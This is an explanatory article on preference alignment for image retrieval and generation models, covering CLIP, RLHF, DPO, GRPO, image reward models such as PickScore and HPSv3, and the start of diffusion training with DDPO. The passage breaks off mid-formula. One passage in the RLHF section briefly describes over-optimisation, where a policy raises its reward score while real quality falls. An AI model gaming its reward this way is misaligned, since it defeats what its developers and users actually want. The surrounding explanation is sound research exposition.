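# Preference alignment for image retrieval and image generation models

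## What is preference alignment, and what is an image retrieval model?

Preference alignment means training a machine learning model further so that it more often produces outputs that a judge prefers. The judge can be a person, another model, or the labels in a dataset. Researchers developed most of the methods on language models, the systems behind chatbots. An image retrieval model scores the pictures in a database against a query, usually a line of text, and returns the highest-scoring ones. Although it doesn't create images, its results can disappoint people in much the same way as a chatbot's answers.

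*Aligning Vision Models with Human Aesthetics in Retrieval* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example query "An IG style pic of sofa", where IG stands for Instagram. Most people who type this have a light, clean, slightly minimalist scene in mind, but the query doesn't say so. A dim snapshot of a sofa in a cluttered room still matches the word "sofa", and a retrieval model may well rank it first. Zhang and colleagues warn that such models can return pictures that match the query exactly but look unappealing, and that some results may be harmful. Results can also be biased. If a search for "a doctor" returned only men, every picture would still match the query. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* that models of this type can amplify the gender and racial biases in their training data.

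The cause is the models' training data. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, OpenAI's widely used model for relating images and text, and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The pairs show which text accompanied which picture, but not whether anyone liked the picture or would have wanted it as a search result. A model that learns only to match images and texts can therefore learn as much from an ugly photograph with an accurate caption as from a beautiful one.

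Language models had the same gap. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the usual training objective for language models "misaligned", because predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Matching images to captions likewise differs from satisfying a searcher, so the remedy that worked for language models looked worth trying on image search.

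### Dual encoders and the contrastive loss

CLIP is a dual encoder: it has one network for images and one for text, and both map their input into the same space. What comes out of either network is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image or the text. The score of a picture for a query is the cosine similarity of their embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

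Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, with each list of numbers treated as an arrow. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP first scales every embedding to length one, so a computer can calculate the similarity very quickly by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

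Training sets the two networks a matching exercise. Each step takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$, which gives a table of $N \times N$ scores. The $N$ true pairs lie on the diagonal. The contrastive loss is low when each diagonal score stands out from the rest of its row and its column:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

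Inside the brackets, the left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct text for image $i$ out of the $N$ texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for text $i$. Minimising the loss raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers the similarity of all other pairs.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose two texts score 0.30 and 0.25 against an image. At a temperature of 0.07, where CLIP starts, the better text is about twice as probable; at 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allow, it is almost 150 times as probable. CLIP learns the temperature during training. Each batch has 32,768 image-text pairs, so each step compares more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are correct.

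Radford and colleagues trace this loss to work on metric learning from 2016, and chose it because it made training more efficient. Their first model, which predicted the words of each caption, learned to recognise object categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that ignored word order. Replacing prediction with matching made the simpler model another four times more efficient. However, the loss treats only the image that came with a caption as correct. If a batch contains two good pictures of red sofas, the loss still pushes each caption away from the other picture.

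### Two-stage search and recall@k

A dual encoder processes the image and the text separately and compares them only in the final similarity score. A search engine can therefore compute and store the embeddings of all its images in advance. When a query arrives, the system runs the text network once and looks for the stored embeddings nearest to the query's embedding. For large collections it uses an approximate search, which finds most of the nearest images without checking every one. Zhang and colleagues used such a search to retrieve the top 400 images for each query from a collection of 75 million.

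Most large systems then add a second stage, a reranker, which is slower but more accurate and reorders only the few hundred candidates from the first stage. It may score relevance more carefully, or it may score something the embeddings were never meant to capture, such as the quality of the photograph. According to Zhang and colleagues, commercial engines such as Google and Bing use a chain of filters and rerankers after the initial match to keep ugly and harmful pictures out of their results. Each added stage takes time, introduces its own biases and needs people to maintain and test it. A reranker also can only reorder what the first stage has found, so if all 400 candidates are drab, the top result will be drab too. Both problems are reasons to build the preference into the retrieval model itself.

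Researchers usually measure a retrieval model by recall@k, the share of queries for which the annotated target is among the first $k$ results. For a set of queries $Q$, with the target of query $q$ at position $\text{rank}(q)$,

$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{rank}(q)\le k\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. On MSCOCO, a standard set of photographs with captions, Zhang and colleagues measured a recall@1 of 37.8% for a version of CLIP. For 37.8% of the captions, in other words, the top result was the very photograph that the caption belonged to. The same model reached 68.7% on Flickr30K, another captioned set. These figures say nothing about whether people would like the results. A model that returns a more attractive photograph which fits the caption equally well scores zero for that query, because the photograph is not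 the annotated one. Preference training can thus improve a search engine without raising its recall, and can even lower the figure.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers first used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a method for goals that are hard to specify. Few people could write down what makes an answer good or a photograph attractive, but most can look at two and pick the one they prefer.

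The best-known example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI. They started from GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, and first trained it on answers that people had written for about 13,000 prompts. A team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two outputs for one prompt with one marked as preferred, so nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs.

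The pairs serve to train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and gives a single number $r(x,y)$, higher for outputs that the judges would prefer. To get from choices to numbers, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of an item winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. Write the strength as $e^{r}$, and let $r_w$ and $r_l$ stand for the scores of two outputs $y_w$ (the winner) and $y_l$ (the loser) for the same prompt. The probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is then

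$$P(y_w \succ y_l)=\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}=\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of the reward model to make the choices in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible, which means minimising

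$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model places all outputs for a prompt on one scale and treats disagreement between judges as noise. That is a strong assumption for matters of taste. Even the contractors for InstructGPT, who worked from detailed written instructions, agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The learned preferences therefore carried over fairly well to other contractors, but Ouyang and colleagues caution that these preferences belong to a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and do not represent human values in general.

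With the reward model in place, the language model can practise without further human judgements. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the language of this field the model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over the outputs $y$ that might follow the input $x$. The aim is

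$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward. The right-hand term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how far it can change to increase the reward.

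Without the penalty, training tends to go wrong because the reward model is only an estimate, reliable on outputs like those it learned from. A policy that drifts far from them can produce outputs that score highly without being good. Training may then keep raising the score while the quality people see falls, which is called over-optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety, since a policy free to maximise reward could settle on a single high-scoring answer.

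RLHF made language models much better at producing answers people prefer. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. The models got worse on some standard language benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates from the original next-word objective.

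### Training without a separate reward model

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed at Stanford, trains the policy on the preference pairs directly. It rests on a known fact about the objective above: for any reward $r$, the best possible policy has the form

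$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy takes the probabilities of the reference model and tilts them towards outputs with high reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a language model this sum runs over every text it could possibly write, so nobody can compute it in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

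$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference model and the pairs. Let $d_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the change in the log-probability of output $y$ since preference training began. The loss, averaged over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, is then

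$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[d_\theta(y_w)-d_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so both changes are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred output more probable, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update. This weighting is necessary because language models that Rafailov and colleagues trained without it could degenerate.

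DPO thus removes the separate reward model, the sampling of new outputs during training and the reinforcement learning. It still needs preference pairs and a reference model, and still assumes the Bradley-Terry model. In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, it did as well as RLHF or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train. But DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and can overfit to them, and Lambert observes that reinforcement learning still gives better results for language models, despite the extra work. For a small research group that wants to adapt an existing image model, simplicity may matter more.

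A later method goes back to reinforcement learning and makes it cheaper. The standard algorithm for RLHF trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that an output counts as good only if it beats the expectation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, scores each one, and takes the group's average as the expectation. Write $\bar r$ for this average and $\sigma_r$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread. Output $i$ with reward $r_i$ then gets the advantage

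$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a limit on the size of each update and usually a KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question. If all of them earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. The rewards need not come from human preferences at all. In *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, a rule-based program checks the answers and the objective has no KL term. A study that uses GRPO may therefore involve no human judgement anywhere, and the name of the algorithm alone does not settle who or what supplied the preferences.

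### Generators and retrieval models

Much of the work on image preferences concerns image generation models, most of which are diffusion models. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. Training gradually adds noise to real images until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse the steps. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Many current systems do this on a compressed version of the image to save computation. Like caption matching, this training fits the model to data rather than to people's preferences, so a diffusion model can produce a plausible image that misses details of the prompt. The formulas for reward models, RLHF and DPO carry over with the image in place of the text, and most image reward models are built to improve these generators.

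A generator creates an output, while a retrieval model chooses one from a fixed collection. Afzali and colleagues treat that choice as a single-step decision: given a query, the policy assigns a probability to each item on a finite list according to its similarity to the query. The formulas above therefore apply to embeddings, but the reward can only change how existing items are ranked. For example, preference training can teach a diffusion model to draw a better-lit sofa, but if the database already contains a photo of a well-lit sofa, it can teach a retrieval model to move that photo from position 300 to position 1.

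## How are human judgements of images turned into a reward?

Training a model to move the well-lit sofa from position 300 to position 1 requires a score for how much people would like each picture. Several research groups have built reward models that provide this score, nearly all of them to improve image generators. They collected the data in much the same way, by asking people to pick the best of two or more images generated from the same prompt.

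### Who chose between which images

One of the earliest large collections of human judgements of images comes from *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers downloaded the history of a Discord channel where people typed prompts to a bot running the image generator Stable Diffusion. The bot usually returned four images, and when a user sent one back to be refined, the researchers counted it as the user's choice. The dataset has 98,807 images and 25,205 choices by 2,659 users, who had no instructions about what to look for. The reward model trained on these choices is called the Human Preference Score (HPS).

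Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app to collect judgements for *Pick-a-Pic*. A visitor writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the visitor chooses again. The version of the dataset used in their experiments has 583,747 training comparisons from 4,375 users. Both these users and those on Discord judged images for their own prompts, so they knew what they had in mind, as people using a search engine do.

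The other two large datasets of 2023 rely on paid judges, who had to interpret prompts written by strangers. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts. Annotators rated four to nine images per prompt for match with the text, fidelity and overall quality, flagged harmful content, and then ranked the images. In two months, they produced 136,892 comparison pairs for 8,878 prompts.

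For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 labellers and 7 checkers without special training in art. The dataset has 798,090 choices between pairs of images, drawn from 433,760 images (which are wrongly described as pairs in the abstract). In the training set, one person ranked each of 107,515 groups of four images. Each ranking gives six pairs, for a total of 645,090 choices. The other 153,000 come from the test set, where ten people ranked each of 400 groups of nine or ten images. The images come from nine generators and from the photographs in MSCOCO. ChatGPT rewrote the DiffusionDB prompts because many were full of style words (15% named the artist Greg Rutkowski).

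The criteria given to the paid judges matter as much as who the judges were. The HPS v2 guidelines put looks before accuracy. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", they rank a clean picture of a cat with elf ears above a blurry, distorted one. Judges should go by the match with the prompt only when two images look about equally good. Under the ImageReward guidelines, fidelity and harmlessness also usually outweigh the match with the text. This is reasonable for judging a generator, which can always produce another image, but not for judging a search engine, where a beautiful picture of the wrong thing is a wrong result.

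The ImageReward annotators found body problems, such as distorted or duplicated limbs, in about 21% of the generated images. A reward model trained on their rankings learns to penalise extra limbs, but this is of little use for retrieving photographs, which rarely have such faults.

### Rating an image without a prompt

The aesthetic predictor from LAION, the group behind a very large public collection of image-text pairs, predates these datasets. According to the HPS paper by Wu and colleagues, it adds a small neural network on top of CLIP's image network to turn an image's embedding into a rating from 1 to 10. It learned from people's scores for individual images, some photographs and some generated. The developers of Stable Diffusion used the predictor to filter their training data.

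The predictor takes no text input, so a search engine could compute each image's rating once, store it, and use it for any query. The drawback is that a photo of a bare white living room gets the same rating for "IG style pic of sofa" as for "student flat after a party".

How well looks alone predict people's choices depends on the images being compared. On the HPS v2 test set, the predictor picks the preferred image 76.8% of the time, compared with 65.1% for plain CLIP, even though CLIP takes the prompt into account. On Pick-a-Pic, the predictor does no better than random guessing. This is probably because the HPS v2 test set mixes weak and strong generators, so one image is often clearly uglier, whereas Pick-a-Pic's images come from a few generators of similar quality.

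### Fine-tuning CLIP on pairs

PickScore (the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic) and HPS v2 have almost the same training recipe. Each starts from a large CLIP model and is trained for 4,000 steps with 128 comparisons per step. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight GPUs.

A single comparison consists of a prompt $x$, two images $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $p=(p_1,p_2)$. The label is $(1,0)$ if the person preferred $y_1$ and $(0,1)$ if they preferred $y_2$. With $v$ for the embedding of the prompt and $u_1$ and $u_2$ for those of the images, all of length one, each image gets its usual CLIP score, divided by the learned temperature:

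$$s_i=\frac{u_i\cdot v}{\tau}$$

A softmax then converts the two scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers each image. For $y_1$ this is

$$\hat p_1=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

The middle step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_1}$. The result is the Bradley-Terry model, with the CLIP score in the place of the reward. Training minimises the KL divergence between the label and the prediction,

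$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=p_1\log\frac{p_1}{\hat p_1}+p_2\log\frac{p_2}{\hat p_2}$$

When one image wins, its $p_i$ is 1 and the other is 0, so only one term is left:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

This is the same loss that trains the reward model in RLHF. At a temperature of 0.01, an image whose cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than the other's scores 1 point higher, which gives it a predicted 73% chance of winning. Pick-a-Pic also has ties, which get the label $(0.5,0.5)$. The loss on a tie is zero when the two scores are equal and grows as they move apart. Kirstain and colleagues give less weight to comparisons whose prompt occurs often in the dataset, so that a few popular prompts don't dominate.

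The formula is also close to CLIP's original contrastive loss, but the two losses compare the right image with different wrong ones. The contrastive loss uses the other images in the batch, which mostly show something else, such as a dog when the caption describes a sofa. The preference loss uses a single wrong image, which is a worse depiction of the same prompt, so CLIP learns to tell a good image of a sofa from a bad one.

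PickScore and HPS v2 are themselves image-text matching models. Each is a dual encoder with a cosine similarity at the end, like the CLIP model it started from. PickScore can therefore be used to search a database as CLIP is, with no reranker or further training. The top results would be the pictures with the highest predicted reward.

It is less certain how well such a search would work, because the preference loss only compares images for the same prompt. It doesn't train the model to rank a dull picture of a sofa above an attractive picture of a dog when the query is "sofa". The model has to retain that ability from CLIP's original training. Kirstain and colleagues tried adding the images of other prompts in the batch as wrong answers, which would have trained this ability directly, but the resulting model predicted people's choices less accurately. They also noticed that PickScore often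 picks more attractive images than CLIP does, and that these sometimes follow the prompt less faithfully. Wu and colleagues saw a similar shift from literal matching towards attractiveness in HPS.

Preference scores are safer to use for reordering images that already fit the query. Kirstain and colleagues came close to testing this when they generated many images for each prompt and had several models choose the best one. Human raters preferred the image PickScore chose to the one plain CLIP chose 71.3% of the time, and to the aesthetic predictor's choice 85.1% of the time. All the candidates were made for the prompt, so the experiment resembles reranking a shortlist more than searching a whole database.

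### ImageReward and its scoring head

ImageReward uses the same Bradley-Terry loss with a different architecture. It builds on the part of BLIP, another pretrained vision-language model, that processes text and image together. The words of the prompt attend to regions of the image through cross-attention. A small network on top, called the scoring head, then turns the combined features into a single number, instead of taking the cosine similarity between separate text and image embeddings.

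With training data from about 8,000 prompts, BLIP reached 65.1% accuracy on held-out comparisons, while a version of CLIP with a similar scoring head reached 63.0%. BLIP with only 1,000 prompts did about as well as CLIP with 8,000. Xu and colleagues also found that training quickly led to overfitting, and they got the best results by freezing 70% of the transformer layers.

ImageReward's score depends on the prompt and the image together, so the model has to process every image again for each new query. In retrieval, it can therefore rerank a few hundred candidates, but it can't search millions of stored embeddings the way PickScore can.

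### How often people agree

People don't agree with one another much more than 65% of the time when they compare images, so an accuracy of 65% is better than it sounds for a task where a coin toss gets 50%. For HPS, Wu and colleagues had several people judge 398 pairs, each with one image from Stable Diffusion and one from the generator DALL·E. People agreed with each other 63.5% of the time, give or take 4.3 points. HPS agreed with people 61.5% of the time, which is closer to the human rate than to plain CLIP's 56.8%.

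These figures imply a ceiling, although it isn't exactly 63.5%. Suppose that a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular image of a pair. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree})=q^2+(1-q)^2$$

while a model that always picks the more popular image agrees with a random person with probability $q$. If all pairs are equally contested, an agreement of 63.5% means that $q$ is about 0.76, so a perfect model of majority taste would match people 76% of the time. If instead people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same perfect model would match them only 63.5% of the time. The real limit lies somewhere between the two. More data or a bigger network cannot push a model past it, as long as the model gives everyone the same score.

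The limit also explains how a reward model can predict users' choices more accurately than a human judge without being better at judging images. PickScore predicted the choices of Pick-a-Pic users with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts, and Kirstain and colleagues call this "superhuman". The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger wanted from the prompt alone. The 2.5-point difference is about a dozen of the 500 test comparisons. PickScore has learned the average taste of thousands of users, which predicts a stranger's choice better than one person's own preference does.

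HPS v2 shows the same pattern. It reaches 83.3% accuracy on its own test set, where two people agree with each other 78.1% of the time, but a single person agrees with the group's averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. The model's score is probably slightly inflated, because Wu and colleagues tuned its training settings on the same test set.

People agree more often when the images differ more, which helps explain why they agree 78% of the time here and only about 64% in the HPS comparison. In the HPS v2 test set, people agreed on 93.1% of the pairs that set Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, an older and weaker generator, but on only 65.2% of those that set it against Stable Diffusion 1.4. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless you know which test set it comes from. The images on the first page of a good search engine are likely to be among the harder ones to compare, because all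 ten fit the query and are decent.

Some of the disagreement also reflects real differences in taste, which a single score has to average away. Pick-a-Pic records which anonymous user made each choice. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these records to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, holding out 50 comparisons per user to check the predictions.

### Reward models built on generative vision-language models

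By 2025 researchers had begun to replace CLIP and BLIP with generative vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text. These models have billions of parameters and were trained on far more varied tasks than matching images to captions.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, combined such a model with a new dataset of 1.17 million comparisons. The dataset adds images from newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs to the HPS v2 data, so that the scale extends up to good real pictures. The researchers used the aesthetic predictor to select the photographs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, after passing a test based on the choices of professional artists. Another part of the data consists of choices that users of the generator Midjourney made for themselves. Of the pairs the annotators judged, the researchers trained only on those with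 more than 95% confidence in the label, which removes much of the disagreement from the training data.

HPSv3 feeds the prompt and the image into Qwen2-VL, a generative vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and a small network turns the resulting features into a score. It writes no text. Instead of a single number, it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\delta$ for each image, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both:

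$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\iint\sigma(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1;\mu_1,\delta_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2;\mu_2,\delta_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve. A wide spread pulls the probability towards 50%, so the model can lower its confidence on a doubtful pair without giving the two images the same mean score.

Ma and colleagues measured the percentage of human choices that each of the main reward models predicted correctly on four test sets.

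| Model | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPS v2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| HPS | 66.7 | 61.2 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The older models generalize poorly to other test sets. HPS v2 beats PickScore on the HPS v2 test set but scores almost seven points lower on Pick-a-Pic. On the HPSv3 test set, which includes images from newer generators and better photographs, none of the older models exceeds 66%, and plain CLIP scores slightly below chance. HPSv3 beats every other model in the table, but its lead is large only on the test set drawn from its own data. On the ImageReward test set, it scores about one point higher than HPS v2 and slightly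 lower than MPS, a CLIP-based model from 2024 that reaches 67.5%.

The size of the underlying model seems to account for most of the gain. A CLIP model that Ma and colleagues trained in the same way on the same data reached 63.5% on the HPSv3 test set. A Qwen2-VL model with two billion parameters reached 66.3%, but did worse than CLIP on the other three test sets. Only the seven-billion-parameter version clearly outperformed CLIP. Predicting a spread instead of a single number added 0.6 points on the HPSv3 test set and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic.

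Other groups have tried to build one judge for many tasks. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) introduced UnifiedReward, also with seven billion parameters, which judges generated images and videos as well as written answers to questions about them. On GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of human votes on generated images, it predicts 70.9% of the choices, excluding ties, compared with 68.4% for HPS v2 and 67.2% for PickScore.

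*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to audio and 3D objects and let the user state a criterion in words, so the verdict on the same pair of images can change with the criterion. For 69,000 of the training pairs, GPT-4o wrote the criterion and decided which output met it, and three other models checked the result. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled the benchmark's 3,725 pairs and discarded those on which they disagreed. In October 2025 the best Omni-Reward result was 73.7% without ties, averaged over nine kinds of task. With ties allowed it fell to 65.4%, slightly behind the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.5%.

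A stated criterion would suit image search well, because it could distinguish a sofa photo meant for an Instagram post from one meant for an insurance claim.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

A generative model can also write out an argument before it gives its verdict. Researchers usually train the model to do this with GRPO. It writes several arguments for the same pair of images and earns a reward for each one that ends by choosing the image the person preferred, but nobody checks the arguments themselves.

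Teaching reward models to reason before judging images has brought small gains. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) taught UnifiedReward to reason in three stages. The model first imitated about 5,000 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning that had reached the right answer, then trained on its own successful reasoning, and finally trained with GRPO on the pairs it had got wrong. Its accuracy on GenAI-Bench images rose from 70.9% to 72.5%. The trained model still scored 71.9% when it answered without writing out its reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the training. GRPO without any reasoning gave 71.3%. Reasoning helped more when the model judged written answers to questions about images, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.8%. Such answers can contain factual errors that reasoning can uncover, but it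 is harder to work out by reasoning which of two images looks better.

An earlier experiment shows that a gain from another change can easily be mistaken for a benefit of reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards*, Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, to reason before rating each image. Its ratings predicted 59.2% of the choices in the ImageReward test set. They then replaced the single rating the model wrote with an average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. That change alone raised the accuracy to 64.9%, about the level of the original ImageReward model. The weighted averages can differ even when two images get the same written rating, so they can break ties.

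*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, made the comparison more direct by training one model on HPS v2 data in three ways and testing each version on ImageReward. Ordinary supervised training reached 66.9% accuracy, GRPO with reasoning reached 67.2%, and GRPO with reasoning and a "listener" reached 67.4%. The listener is a frozen model that sees the argument but not the verdict, and training gave extra reward for arguments that led it to the right image. The test set has 6,399 comparisons, so differences this small could be due to chance.

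They also tested whether the models' verdicts depend on their written reasoning. On 5,139 clear-cut pairs from newer generators, they replaced the reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking." The ordinary reasoning model was 72% accurate with its reasoning and 73% without it, so the text made no measurable difference. The model trained with the listener was 76% accurate with its reasoning and 70% without it. This is the best evidence so far that written reasoning can help with images, though only when the training ties the verdict to the reasoning. Even then, another model judged that 8.3% of the verdicts contradicted the reasoning before them.

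Reasoning also takes time. UnifiedReward needs about one second for a direct answer and three for one with a brief explanation. Scoring a shortlist of 400 images one by one would take almost seven minutes, even with direct answers. A search engine could use a judge like this to prepare training data in advance, but not while someone is waiting for results. PickScore and HPS v2 are less accurate, but they can search as quickly as CLIP.

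## How are image generators trained on such a reward?

A reward model scores finished images but doesn't change the generator that makes them. Training the generator with RLHF or DPO requires $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model produces output $y$ for prompt $x$. A language model assigns a probability to each word as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. A diffusion model provides no such probability for a finished image.

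To see why, write $z_T$ for the noise the model starts from, $z_t$ for the image with $t$ denoising steps still to go, and $z_0=y$ for the finished image. Many paths lead from noise to the same picture, and its probability adds up all of them:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\int p(z_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,x)\,dz_1\cdots dz_T$$

Each $z_t$ consists of thousands of numbers, so nobody can compute this integral exactly. Retrieval models don't have this problem because they choose from a finite list. For generators, researchers had to find ways to train without the exact probability.

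### Treating each denoising step as an action

The probability of a single denoising step is easy to compute, even though the probability of the whole image isn't. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in a method called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats image generation as a series of decisions. At each step, the policy takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward comes only after the last step.

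A standard sampler draws each new image from a bell curve with a fixed spread $\sigma_t$, centred on the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$. The log-probability of a step is therefore just a squared distance plus a constant:

$$\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,x)=-\frac{\lVert z_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(z_t,x,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}$$

DDPO maximises the average reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ by following its gradient, which needs only these single-step terms:

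$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,x)\Big]$$

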